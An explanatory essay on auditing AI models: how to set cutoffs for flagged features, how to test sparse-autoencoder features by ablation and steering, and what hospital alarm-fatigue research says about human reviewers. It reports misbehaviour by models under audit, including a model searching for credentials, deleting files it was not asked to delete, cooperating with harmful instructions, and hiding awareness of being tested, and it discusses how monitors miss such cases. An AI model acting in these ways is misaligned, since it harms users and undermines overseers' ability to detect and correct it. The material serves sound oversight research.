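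OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents produced a similarly short list of alerts. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of agent runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. It raised none at the highest severity.

### Strict and loose cutoffs

The case for a strict cutoff is that findings have to be credible. An audit may delay a model's release or lead to accusations that a company trained a deceptive system, and a few false accusations can discredit the true ones. A long list of weak flags also lets an investigator pick the ones that fit a favourite theory. Reviewers' attention is limited too. Yang and colleagues recount that security software raised alerts before the data breach at the American retailer Target, but the team failed to act on them.

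The case for a loose cutoff is that missing a real problem can be far worse than reviewing a false flag. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept more false flags when comparing models for the same reason. Every additional check, including human review, misses some real problems. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a security team whose analysts are right 90% of the time. Compared with minimal review, having them review every alert cuts the false alarm rate from 12.6% to 0.7% but lowers detection from 97.1% to 88.5%.

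Both arguments are sound, but they concern different decisions. A strict cutoff suits a public claim that something is wrong with a model. An auditor choosing what to read next doesn't need a fixed error rate, because they can stop when time runs out or when the next flag's score is too low to justify an hour of work.

A report with two tiers can serve both purposes. The first tier contains findings that meet a stated FDR target, calculated over all the tests in the audit. The second contains leads ranked by expected harm per hour of review, and the auditor doesn't claim that any particular lead is real. The auditor also reports how many leads there were, how many were reviewed and what the reviewers found. The sabotage flag from the first table would belong in the second tier because it misses the FDR target, but a reviewer would still examine it first.

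Moving a lead to the first tier because it looks interesting would void the FDR guarantee. New evidence, such as a fresh experiment or a log of the model reading the answers, can justify moving it, but the report should list such leads separately from those that passed the statistical test. A serious lead can also justify a temporary measure before anyone has confirmed it. For example, delaying a release for a day while someone reads 20 transcripts requires much weaker evidence than cancelling the release.

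## Confirming a flag by changing the model's activations

A feature can correlate with bad behaviour without contributing to it. It may respond to something in the prompt that tends to accompany the behaviour, as the "cryptographic keys" feature in GPT-2 did. It may be a by-product, such as a guilt feature that becomes active after the model has already decided to cheat. Or it may carry the same information as a second feature, with only the second affecting the output. To find out whether a feature contributes, an auditor has to change it and observe what the model does.

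The main checks, from cheapest to most expensive, are:

1. Test the label on new text, to find out what the feature responds to.
2. Estimate from the model's gradients how much the output would change if the feature changed.
3. Ablate the feature by removing it from the activations and rerunning the model.
4. Steer the model with the feature's direction at several strengths.
5. Repeat the experiments on prompts that played no part in choosing the feature.
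6. Look for support from a method that is likely to fail for different reasons.

Suppose an auditor has 300 flagged features and 200 prompts. Gradient estimates for all 300 features take 200 forward and 200 backward passes, one of each per prompt. Ablating the features one at a time takes 60,000 runs, and steering at six strengths takes 360,000, often with a long answer to generate. If the auditor first uses the gradients to narrow the list to 30 features, ablation takes 6,000 runs and steering takes 36,000.

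### Testing the label

Labels are cheap to produce. In 2024 the non-profit research group EleutherAI put the cost of labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features with an open model at $1,300, or less than a tenth of a cent per feature. But a label can be far too broad and still score well. In one example from *SAEExplainer* (2026), Neuronpedia, a public database of features, had labelled a feature as web development instructions. New texts based on that label didn't activate the feature at all, because it responded to the programming language Dart.

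A comparison with random texts might not reveal this mistake. A passage about Dart fits the label and a recipe doesn't, so a judge who relied on the label would guess correctly both times. The mistake shows up only with other web development texts, such as ones about JavaScript, where the judge would expect activity and there is none.

*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) tests feature labels against close negatives, which are sentences that resemble a feature's typical examples but don't activate it. These tests showed that existing labelling methods tend to produce labels that are too broad and to ignore that one feature can respond to several unrelated things. The paper improved labels by describing each feature as a set of separate components and repeatedly refining the description through a branching search.

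Label scores also depend on how the auditor computes them. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues varied the scoring pipeline for two models and four types of score in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, and found that the scores don't reflect stable properties of the features. A score of 0.9 therefore means little unless the auditor can compare it with other features' scores from the same pipeline.

In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied a harsher test to features that seem to represent reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that differed most between worked solutions and ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of each feature's most activating words into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features became more active, counting small increases.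 In the 14 main combinations, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large increase.

The researchers examined 248 of the features that didn't respond to inserted words. They used Gemini 3 Pro to guess what each feature detected, then to write ordinary text that should activate it and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

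This is a severe test, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and a feature that tracks reasoning well but imperfectly could fail. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that reasoning may be spread across many features. But an auditor could test a "deception" feature in the same way, by adding the word "secretly" to a recipe and by rewriting a deceptive plan in neutral business language. If the feature activates on the recipe but not on the rewritten plan, it needs a new label. The feature may still affect behaviour, so this test alone can't show whether the flag is a false positive.

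### Why activity does not determine the effect

Even an accurate label describes only what activates a feature. Guo and colleagues use an example with two prompts to show why observations alone can't determine what an intervention will do. Let x₁ and x₂ be the activations on those prompts, and F(x) the model's output for activations x. Choose a direction v, of length 1, at right angles to x₁ − x₂, and imagine a second model whose output is

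G(x) = F(x) + t v·(x − x₁)

The added term is zero at x₁, and also at x₂ because x₂ − x₁ has no component along v. The two models therefore give the same outputs on both prompts, and any correlation, rank test or probe gives the same result for both models. But if the auditor steers by adding εv to the activations, the effects in the two models differ by εt. Since t can be any number, the observations are compatible with any steering effect, positive or negative.

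More prompts cover more directions, but n prompts can cover at most n − 1, and activations have hundreds or thousands. Guo and colleagues measured effects in groups of at most 11 similar prompts, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions a group covered.

Correlations can mislead even when the prompts cover every direction. Suppose two features nearly always have the same strength, but the output depends only on the second. A regression on the first feature alone predicts that raising it by one unit will raise the output by about one unit, although the true effect is zero.

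### Estimating the effect from gradients

An auditor with access to the model can avoid this problem. The gradient ∇F gives the slope of the output in every direction, including directions that no prompt has explored. If H is the activation and Δ is the edit, the estimated change in the output is

Δ · ∇F(H)

For an ablation, at every token where the feature is active, Δ is the feature's direction multiplied by minus its strength. The auditor computes the gradient once per prompt and can then estimate the effect of any feature with simple arithmetic. Anthropic sometimes used gradients this way to find features that mattered in Mythos Preview.

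Guo and colleagues tested these estimates on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one SAE for each model. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, finding antonyms and simple arithmetic. They used 7,063 prompts to choose features and 1,755 others to measure effects. Predictions from gradients were correct about the direction of the effect of removing a feature in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for predictions from correlations, made here by a linear probe.

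The probe reads only the last token of the prompt, so it predicts no change for a feature that is active only on earlier tokens. The researchers count that as a wrong answer, so the probe's figures don't mean that it is worse than a coin toss. When the researchers gave the probes an average over the whole prompt, almost all of these predictions of no change disappeared. The new predictions still disagreed with the gradient about the direction in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the type of average.

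The probes also overestimated effect sizes. For features that passed the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure, the slope from the gradient was typically 3% to 5% of the slope from the probe.

In the "Turkish" example, the gradients closely predicted the effects of removing two features. Removing the top-ranked feature had almost no effect on the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd-ranked one raised it by about five percentage points, even though the first edit was four times as large. On a similar prompt about Italy, removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised the probability of "Italian" by less than one percentage point, so one prompt is a poor guide to the size of an effect.

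A gradient is a slope at one point, so it predicts an edit's effect less reliably as the edit gets larger. When Guo and colleagues steered with a feature at the highest strength it had reached naturally, the gradient still predicted the direction of the effect correctly in nearly all cases. At five times that strength, the actual effect usually differed from the gradient's estimate by more than half the estimate's size.

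Some SAEs also respond in jumps. A TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the others to zero. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) points out that a small change in scores can alter which features are kept, making a feature's strength jump. An estimate of one feature's effect on later ones will miss this if it assumes that the same features stay selected.

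### Removing the feature

Ablation measures the effect directly, but the result depends on how it is done. An SAE never rebuilds activations perfectly, so replacing them with the SAE's version changes more than the feature being tested. Guo and colleagues avoid this by subtracting only the feature's own contribution from the original activations. The auditor also has to choose between setting the feature to zero and setting it to its average. If a feature is nearly always somewhat active, setting it to zero may put the model in a state it never reaches in use.

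A feature that contributes to bad behaviour can fail this check. The model may have a backup pathway that takes over, or the feature may be one of 40 near-copies, so that removing it leaves most of the signal in place. The auditor can remove related features together, but a larger edit is more likely to disrupt the model in other ways.

Guo and colleagues tested such groups of up to ten features, choosing them on one set of prompts and removing them on another. Groups chosen by gradient had larger effects than groups chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task, and larger effects than the top features from the BH-filtered list in 23. So a filtered list can be a reasonable place to look for features with real effects, even though its ranking is a poor indicator of how large those effects are.

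### Steering at more than one strength

Depending on the strength, amplifying a feature can suppress the behavior it represents instead of promoting it. In the session where Mythos Preview searched for credentials, strongly amplifying the "unsafe and risky code" feature often made the model refuse. In some other settings, Anthropic found that moderate amplification made the bad action more common, and that refusals replaced it only at higher strengths.

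Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the action and the idea that it is wrong. In this explanation, a small increase activates the concept of the action, while a large one triggers refusal. The ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all negative, including "hateful" and "disgusted", which fits this explanation. But the similarity was only about 0.13, where 1 means identical, so the support is modest.

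The next table uses invented numbers to show how this can mislead an auditor. Strength is the length of the edit as a share of the average activation's length.

| Steering strength | Unsafe action | Refusal | Ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| 0 | 30% | 5% | 65% |
| +0.05 | 45% | 15% | 40% |
| +0.10 | 10% | 80% | 10% |

An auditor who tried only a strength of +0.10 would conclude that the feature prevents the unsafe action, while one who tried only +0.05 would conclude that the feature causes it. The rate of unsafe actions is the same at −0.10 and +0.10, but for opposite reasons. The auditor therefore needs to test several strengths in both directions and record what the model did instead of the unsafe action. If none of the strengths has an effect, the edits may have been too weak, so the report should give the range tested.

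Edits can also be too strong. Ma and colleagues amplified three supposed reasoning features in Gemma-3-12B, each by twice its highest natural strength. Accuracy on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% respectively. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%. The score of 13.6% suggests that the edit often stopped the model from giving a usable answer, so the drop isn't proof that the feature matters for reasoning.

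A control can detect this kind of damage. When Anthropic suppressed directions for test awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview, it also steered with directions unrelated to safety, made from pairs of sentences such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". It kept the edits to about a tenth of the average activation's length, roughly the limit before strange outputs became noticeable. If an unrelated direction at the same strength changes behaviour just as much, the experiment provides no evidence for the flagged feature.

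An auditor can calculate a p-value for this comparison with the formula used for random networks, substituting control directions for the networks. With 19 controls, the lowest possible p-value is 0.05.

### Error control when only the top flags are tested

Auditors rarely intervene on every feature. They may rank 32,768 features and ablate only the top 30. If they use new prompts for the ablations, the luck that helped some features into the top 30 doesn't inflate the results, and BH corrects for only 30 tests. At a 10% target, if only one feature has an effect, its p-value must be 0.0033 or lower, compared with 0.000003 if the auditor had tested the whole dictionary. Reaching 0.0033 by comparing the feature with control directions takes at least 299 of them.

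If there are too few prompts to split, the auditor can count every ranked feature as a test and give those without an ablation a p-value of 1. The Bonferroni correction is then valid however the auditor chose the 30 to ablate. BH may not be, because the selection can make the p-values depend on each other in unknown ways. An auditor who wants to keep adding prompts until the result is clear can use e-processes from ablations, like those Khera uses.

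Using several checks on one feature also affects the error rate. If ablation gives a p-value of 0.004 and steering gives 0.03, the p-value for the claim that both have an effect is the larger one, 0.03. The p-value for the claim that at least one has an effect is twice the smaller one, 0.008. Trying six steering strengths and reporting the best result likewise counts as six tests, unless the auditor confirms the chosen strength on new prompts.

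The new prompts should also be varied, because 200 prompts from one template can provide much less evidence than 200 unrelated ones. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, the gradient-chosen groups had an average advantage over the BH-filtered list of 0.49 standard deviations of the output. Resampling prompts within each task gave a 95% interval of 0.36 to 0.60. Resampling the tasks as well widened it to −0.18 to 1.44, so the advantage may not carry over to other tasks.

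Each extra check also discards some real problems. If each of the six checks passes 90% of them and the failures are independent, only 53% pass all six. When a flagged problem could have serious consequences, it may therefore be better to move the flag down the list after a failed check than to drop it.

### Support from an independent method

Agreement between two methods is most informative when they have different weaknesses. Anthropic looked for unspoken test awareness in Mythos Preview with a probe and with a verbalizer, which describes activations in words. The probe's scores were noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results. Anthropic was more confident about transcripts that scored in the probe's top 5% and also had verbalizer descriptions that mentioned a test.

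Some agreement will occur by chance. If a verbalizer flags 7% of a model's turns and a probe flags 5%, they will both flag about 35 of every 10,000 turns even if their flags are independent. The four examples Anthropic published can't show whether the methods agreed more often than that. An auditor should report the observed overlap next to the overlap expected by chance.

In the audits, 7.6% of turns showed test awareness, mostly unspoken, compared with only seven of about 2,700 turns where the verbalizer found it in ordinary Claude Code sessions within the company. The verbalizer is therefore not flagging everything, but it may be responding to how artificial the audits look rather than to anything the model concludes from them. The steering experiment helps distinguish these two explanations, because suppressing the directions for test awareness moderately increased misaligned behaviour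 in the audits, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. Deception and power-seeking changed little.

Observation and intervention also gave consistent results in Anthropic's study of destructive actions, such as deleting files the user had not asked to delete. The researchers cut real Claude Code transcripts just before such an action and let the model continue under steering. Directions for positive emotions such as "peaceful" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Directions for frustration or caution had the opposite effect. In transcripts without steering, positive-emotion directions were more active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses to think. Ranking features by how alarming their labels sound would therefore have given "peaceful" a low priority for review, despite its link to destructive actions.

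### What a confirmed effect leaves open

The "peaceful" direction can affect destructive behaviour without being a fault in the model. It may be useful in other conversations, so suppressing it everywhere could cause new problems. Guo and colleagues also note that the effect of an edit doesn't show whether a feature is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, or the only mechanism behind it. If an ablation stops sabotage on 200 prompts, another mechanism could still produce sabotage on a different prompt.

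The experiment may also push the model into a state it never reaches on its own. If a feature causes harm only at five times its highest natural strength, that is weak evidence about what the model will do in use. Harm within the feature's normal range, on prompts like those users write, would be more worrying.

Steering experiments don't measure how often the behaviour occurs, either. Transcripts cut just before a destructive action are deliberately chosen to be unusual, so a model that acts destructively in 30% of the replays might do so in only a tiny fraction of ordinary sessions. To estimate that fraction, the auditor needs a random sample of real use. The results also may not hold for the final version of Mythos Preview, because Anthropic ran these experiments on earlier versions and a feature's effect can change with further training.

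## What hospital alarm studies show about human reviewers

Hospital wards are the best-measured setting in which people respond to alarms that are mostly false. Bedside monitors track a patient's heart rhythm, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sound an alarm when a reading leaves a set range. A nurse then has to decide whether to interrupt other work to check on the patient.

Jacques and Williams (2016), in *Reducing the Safety Hazards of Monitor Alert and Alarm Fatigue*, describe alarm fatigue as a loss of sensitivity that occurs when busy workers get so many safety alerts that they respond more slowly or miss important ones. A slow response doesn't prove fatigue, though, because the nurse may be busy with another patient or have good reason to think the alarm can wait.

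### False alarms and true alarms that need no action

For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 210 hours of care for 40 children and classified the alarms. They called an alarm valid if it correctly described the patient's condition. A valid alarm was also actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation.

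| | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms about the patient's condition | 1,014 | 1,431 |
| Valid | 75.6% | 38.9% |
| Actionable | 12.9% | 1.0% |

Most of the alarms that needed no action were true in intensive care but false on the ward. Removing every false alarm and nothing else would have raised the share of alarms that needed action only from 12.9% to about 17% in intensive care, and from 1.0% to 2.6% on the ward. Limiting the false discovery rate in an audit has the same weakness, since it doesn't remove flags that are correct but harmless.

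### Why most alarms are false

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco in March 2013. They counted more than 2.5 million alarms from 461 patients. Most were silent on-screen messages, but about 380,000 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day.

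Four nurse-researchers judged all 12,671 alarms of six types that warn of abnormal heart rhythms and found 88.8% of them false, a precision of about 11%. They judged 67% of the alarms for a stopped heart to be false, compared with 32% of those for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. The researchers reviewed only events that had set off an alarm, so they couldn't measure how many dangerous rhythms the monitors missed.

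One patient produced 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms. Even if all of those were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too, so this patient doesn't explain the overall result. But 12,671 alarms from 250 patients are much weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated events. Alarms were also unevenly spread in Berlin, where *The influence of patient characteristics on the alarm rate* (Sinno, Shay and colleagues, 2022) found a median of 119 alarms per patient per day, with a range from 1 to 9,438.

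Drew and colleagues traced many of the false alarms to how the monitors used their data. Each monitor recorded seven leads, which are different electrical views of the heart. The patient with 5,725 alarms had a weak signal in six leads and a good one in the seventh. If the software had used all seven, it could have counted the heartbeats correctly. In 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart, heartbeats were visible in at least one lead. Poor signal quality affected only about 9% of the false alarms.

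Other alarms repeated something that staff already knew. One patient had a persistent irregular heartbeat with an average rate of 130 to 135 beats per minute, and the default alarm limit was 130. Nobody changed the settings, so the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms per hour for six days.

Some true alarms didn't call for treatment either. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal if it lasts. Excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode, the researchers confirmed 168 ventricular tachycardia alarms as true. Only 12 of those episodes lasted 30 seconds or more, the usual threshold for treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening.

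*Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (Fernandes, Miles and Lucena, 2020) summarises a 1994 study by Lawless in which the staff of a children's intensive care unit recorded 2,176 alarms in one week. They classed 68% as false and 26% as the result of staff handling the patient or equipment. Only 119 alarms, or about 5%, led to a change in treatment. The staff made these judgements while caring for patients, which is less reliable than reviewing recordings later. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) covered 24 observational studies, in which 74% to 99% of alarms needed no action.

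### Deaths linked to alarms

Drew and colleagues describe a widely reported death in 2010. A monitor sounded several alarms for low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators attributed this to alarm fatigue, which they concluded had contributed to the death.

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012, 94 of them in hospitals. According to ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, 80 of the patients died, 13 permanently lost some function and five needed extra care or a longer stay. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Alert, Issue 50* names alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor. An incident could involve several factors, and the alert also lists 36 cases in which someone had wrongly turned off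 an alarm, 30 with a missing or inadequate alarm system, 25 with alarms that staff couldn't hear everywhere and 21 with unsuitable settings.

These reports show that missed alarms can kill, but not how often they do. Health care providers under-report such incidents, and a death is more likely to prompt a report than a near miss, so the 80 deaths don't mean that 82% of missed alarms are fatal. The Joint Commission warns against using the data to judge how often such events happen. Some of the listed faults, such as alarms that never sounded, also have nothing to do with fatigue.

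### Does exposure to false alarms slow people down?

Bonafide and colleagues compared nurses' response times with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. They used only potentially critical alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room. The table gives the time in minutes until the nurse entered or looked in through a door or window.

| Earlier non-actionable alarms | Intensive care, observed median | Intensive care, model estimate | Ward, observed median | Ward, model estimate |
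|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 7.7 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 15.6 |

The model's estimated response times rise steadily with the number of earlier alarms in both intensive care and the ward, but the observed median on the ward was lowest in the group with the most earlier alarms. The slowing on the ward came from the longest delays. Nurses there responded to three quarters of new alarms within 17.8 minutes when there had been few earlier ones, and within 57.6 minutes when there had been 80 or more. The groups with the most earlier alarms were small, with 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward.

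The study was too small to adjust for differences between nurses or patients. A child who sets off many alarms may differ from other children in age or illness, and a nurse with several demanding patients may respond slowly because of the workload. Four of the 36 nurses also said they responded faster because of the cameras.

A larger study by the same group didn't confirm the result. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the researchers filmed 38 nurses and 100 children, whose monitors produced 11,745 alarms, only 50 of them actionable. This time the analysis accounted for several factors at once, and non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time.

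Response times varied with the type of alarm, the nurse's number of patients and the child's earlier alarms. Nurses took a median of 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for lethal heart rhythms, compared with 10.4 minutes for other alarms. They took 3.5 minutes if they had one patient and 10.6 if they had more than two. If the child had already had an alarm that needed intervention, they took 5.5 minutes instead of 10.7. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that the average response to actionable alarms was under a minute, and suggests that the nurses were good at predicting which alarms mattered. That suggestion is based on at most 50 alarms, and a nurse may already have known that a child was in trouble.

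Fatigue could also build up over years, too slowly to show up in a two-hour window. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded in 4.4 minutes, and the others in 8.8. Experienced nurses may have learned to ignore alarms, or they may be better at telling which ones can wait, and response times alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Paine and colleagues describe another study of alarm exposure, on an adult ward. Nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms, compared with 42 to 45 seconds for the others. The number of false alarms did not affect response time, which suggests that workload may slow nurses more than lost trust does.

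*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. About 85% were technical alarms, such as those for a loose sensor. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms in a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones in 132 seconds. As alarms became more frequent, the median rose much faster for low-severity alarms (one second for every 4.8 extra alarms per hour) than for high-severity ones (one second for every 128).

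Staff seem to keep up their response to the most serious alarms by letting the others wait, which is reasonable triage. But staff confirm an alarm by pressing a button on the monitor, and the person who presses it may not have examined the patient properly. Johansson and colleagues also couldn't tell true alarms from false ones or measure how many alarms each nurse had heard.

These observational studies can show that slow responses and frequent alarms occur together, and can rule out a large effect in the places they cover, but they can't separate the effect of alarms from that of a busy shift. A crowded department has both more alarms and fewer available staff. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to vary the number of false alarms at random while keeping the workload the same.

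Fernandes and colleagues cite a finding that nurses match their response rate to how reliable they think the alarms are. If they believe 10% of alarms are true, they respond to about 10%. If they chose that 10% at random, they would miss nine out of ten real emergencies. The quick responses to actionable alarms in the larger video study suggest that nurses choose much better than chance.

### What reduced the number of alarms

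Paine and colleagues found eight studies of changes that a hospital could make with existing equipment. The table gives five of them.

| Change | Effect on alarms | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|
| Lower oxygen limit, 85% instead of 90% (randomised) | 61% fewer | More patients with low oxygen for over a minute, 6% instead of 2% |
| Wider limits and new severity levels for heart monitors | 89% fewer audible alarms | No increase in adverse events |
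| Wider limits, delays, daily new electrodes and earlier end of monitoring | From 180 to 40 per patient per day | No missed emergencies |
| Daily new electrodes alone | 46% fewer per bed | Not measured |
| Disposable wires (randomised) | 29% fewer signal-loss alarms | No adverse outcomes |

The oxygen trial is the most informative because it randomised a single change and measured patient outcomes. The change reduced the number of alarms, but some of the alarms it removed had apparently prompted staff to act before a patient's oxygen fell further. Only five of the eight studies measured safety, and several combined so many changes that nobody can tell which one worked. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a 2026 review by Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, also links programmes with several components to fewer non-actionable alarms.

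A short delay before an alarm sounds gives a brief disturbance time to pass. Fernandes and colleagues cite delays that reduced false alarms by 25% to 67%. Drew and colleagues calculate that with a ten-second delay, ventricular tachycardia alarms would have sounded for only 25 of the 168 true episodes, or 85% fewer. They reject a 30-second delay because every episode that lasted that long was an emergency.

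Estimates from old recordings are usually too optimistic. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates that slightly wider limits and a ten-second delay together could remove 55% of low-oxygen alarms and 97% of slow-heartbeat alarms, but describes these figures as hypothetical maximums. An oxygen reading that falls below 90% may go on to fall below 88%, in which case the lower limit would only postpone the alarm.

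The evidence for removing repeats and combining signals is weaker, because Drew and colleagues proposed both changes but didn't test them on patients. A monitor could alert staff only when an irregular heartbeat starts and ends, and could check all seven leads before reporting a stopped heart. The hospital did silence one type of alarm for a condition that needs no treatment, and the researchers expected this to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month.

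New settings may not help if staff struggle with the equipment. In the pilot project *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service*, an intensive care unit turned off many minor alarms, delayed the oxygen alarm by ten seconds and trained its nurses, but this was not enough to reduce alarm fatigue. Sowan, Staggers and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, gave 30 intensive care nurses 40 routine tasks on a monitor. Half couldn't troubleshoot a false heart alarm, and only four could record a strip of the heart signal. In the San Francisco study, the one clean lead that showed an alarm was false was often not on the display, so a nurse would have had to print it.

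Making alarms more sensitive doesn't reliably help either. *Do higher alarm thresholds for arterial blood pressure* compares 4,222 patients before and after a hospital set its monitors to warn earlier of low blood pressure during surgery. The average share of low readings stayed the same. Patients were 16% less likely to have any episode of low pressure, but in operations where low pressure was already common, it became more common. Anaesthetists may have turned off an alarm that sounded too often, though the study didn't measure this.

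### People miss more when targets are rare

Alarm studies mostly measure how soon someone looks, while visual search experiments measure whether people notice a problem once they are looking, which is closer to an auditor's work. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to find tools among overlapping pictures of other objects, a rough imitation of airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

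When tools were rare, people learned that the answer was nearly always "nothing there", so they gave up sooner and needed stronger evidence to report a tool, even though the images were no harder to read. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that much of the effect disappeared in a simple search if people could correct their last answer, which suggests that some misses were hasty responses. Later experiments with harder searches still produced many misses.

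If the same miss rates held for audit flags, a filter could help people find more real problems, even though it drops some. If 1% of the flags in a queue were real problems, a reviewer would catch 70% of them. If a filter raised that share to 10% but dropped 5% of the real problems, the reviewer would catch 84% of the remaining ones, or about 80% of the original total. The filter would reduce the number found only if it dropped more than about 17% of the real problems. This calculation assumes that the problems the filter keeps are no harder to recognise than the ones it drops.

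These exact rates are unlikely to hold in an audit, because reading a long transcript takes minutes and involves judgement, while checking a search image takes seconds. The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over, because a reviewer who has dismissed 200 flags in a row has a similar reason to expect nothing in the next one.

### What carries over to audits

A bedside alarm is urgent, and the nurse can usually find out within minutes whether it was right. An audit flag can often wait until the next day. Reviewers can read flags in batches, with the full record in front of them, and a second person can check the result. A delay of minutes therefore has no direct counterpart in an audit, unless the flag comes from a live monitor that could still stop an agent. A reviewer closing a flag after a quick glance is a closer equivalent of a slow response, but none of these hospital studies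 measured that.

The researchers who judged the San Francisco alarms are a better comparison for auditors than the nurses on the ward. They had a written protocol, all seven leads and time to scroll back and forth. Two of them judged 300 alarms separately and agreed on 95%, and the group left only 15 of the 12,671 alarms undecided. Calm review with good evidence can evidently settle most alarms. But heart rhythms have agreed definitions, and a blood pressure trace can often confirm what the heart was doing, while reviewers deciding whether a model meant to deceive have no comparable trace to check.

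Agreement between reviewers also means less when problems are rare. Two people who each dismiss 99% of flags at random will agree about 98% of the time. An auditor should therefore report a measure that corrects for chance, such as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.86 for the San Francisco alarms.

#### Fixes that transfer, and fixes that are only analogies

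Of the practices in the hospital studies, merging repeated flags transfers most directly to interpretability audits. Before review begins, the auditor can count flags by feature, task and prompt template to see whether one source produces most of them. Muting that source would be a mistake, because real problems can cluster as much as false ones. In the San Francisco study, the patient with the implanted device accounted for 334 of the 502 true ventricular tachycardia alarms. Reviewers should see the repeated flags as one entry, with a few examples and a total.

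Just as hospitals can set alarm limits for each patient, auditors can set separate thresholds for different kinds of transcript, such as chats and long agent runs. This works well as long as someone knows why a score is usually high. A nurse can safely raise the heart rate limit for a patient whose irregular heartbeat is already being treated, but an auditor who raises a threshold because a model often scores high on deception may be accepting a fault as normal.

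Combining signals to rule out false alarms also works in interpretability audits if the signals come from different sources. When a heart monitor signals that a heart has stopped, a blood pressure reading can show that it is still pumping. Similarly, a log of tool calls can show whether a model ran the tests it reported. Two overlapping features from the same dictionary protect much less against false alarms because they can fail together, like two ECG leads that share a loose electrode.

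Alarm delays and electrode replacement are only loosely analogous to changes in an audit. Delaying an alarm works for blood oxygen because a brief dip often corrects itself before it does harm. The nearest equivalent in an audit would be to ignore a feature unless it stays active for many tokens, but a false statement may take up only a few tokens and doesn't correct itself. Replacing electrodes supports the general idea of repairing a bad detector instead of asking people to tolerate it, but the 46% reduction isn't evidence about relabelling features.

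In both hospitals and audits, wider limits can cause reviewers to miss real cases. A hospital can check for this by counting patients with low oxygen. An auditor needs a separate test of recall, because a shorter queue looks like an improvement even if it leaves out real problems.

#### Workload and responsibility

None of the hospital studies gives a safe number of flags per reviewer. The larger video study found that nurses responded slightly more slowly with each hour of a shift and much faster if they had only one patient. These findings are a reason to avoid long review sessions and competing duties.

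Auditors can measure fatigue better than hospitals can, because they control the order of the flags. If software shuffles the queue, flags at the end of a session should be no different on average from those at the start, so a drop in the share that reviewers escalate would suggest fatigue. When problems are rare, reviewers must read many flags before such a drop can be detected, so changes in the time spent per flag may reveal fatigue sooner.

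A second reader can catch some of what the first misses, but as with language models, their misses will overlap, because the same subtle cases are hard for everyone and both readers expect to find nothing. The second reader should not know the first reader's verdict, and each should be clearly responsible for their own. Staff in the Swedish emergency departments described alarms that kept beeping because everyone assumed someone else would respond. Double reading doubles the hours, so it makes most sense for flags where a miss would be serious.

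#### Feedback

The nurses in the larger video study could learn from experience because they regularly saw whether an alarm had been right. Auditors often never find out whether they judged a flag correctly. They get no feedback when they dismiss a subtle case of deception or when they correctly dismiss a harmless transcript, so years of practice may increase their confidence more than their accuracy.

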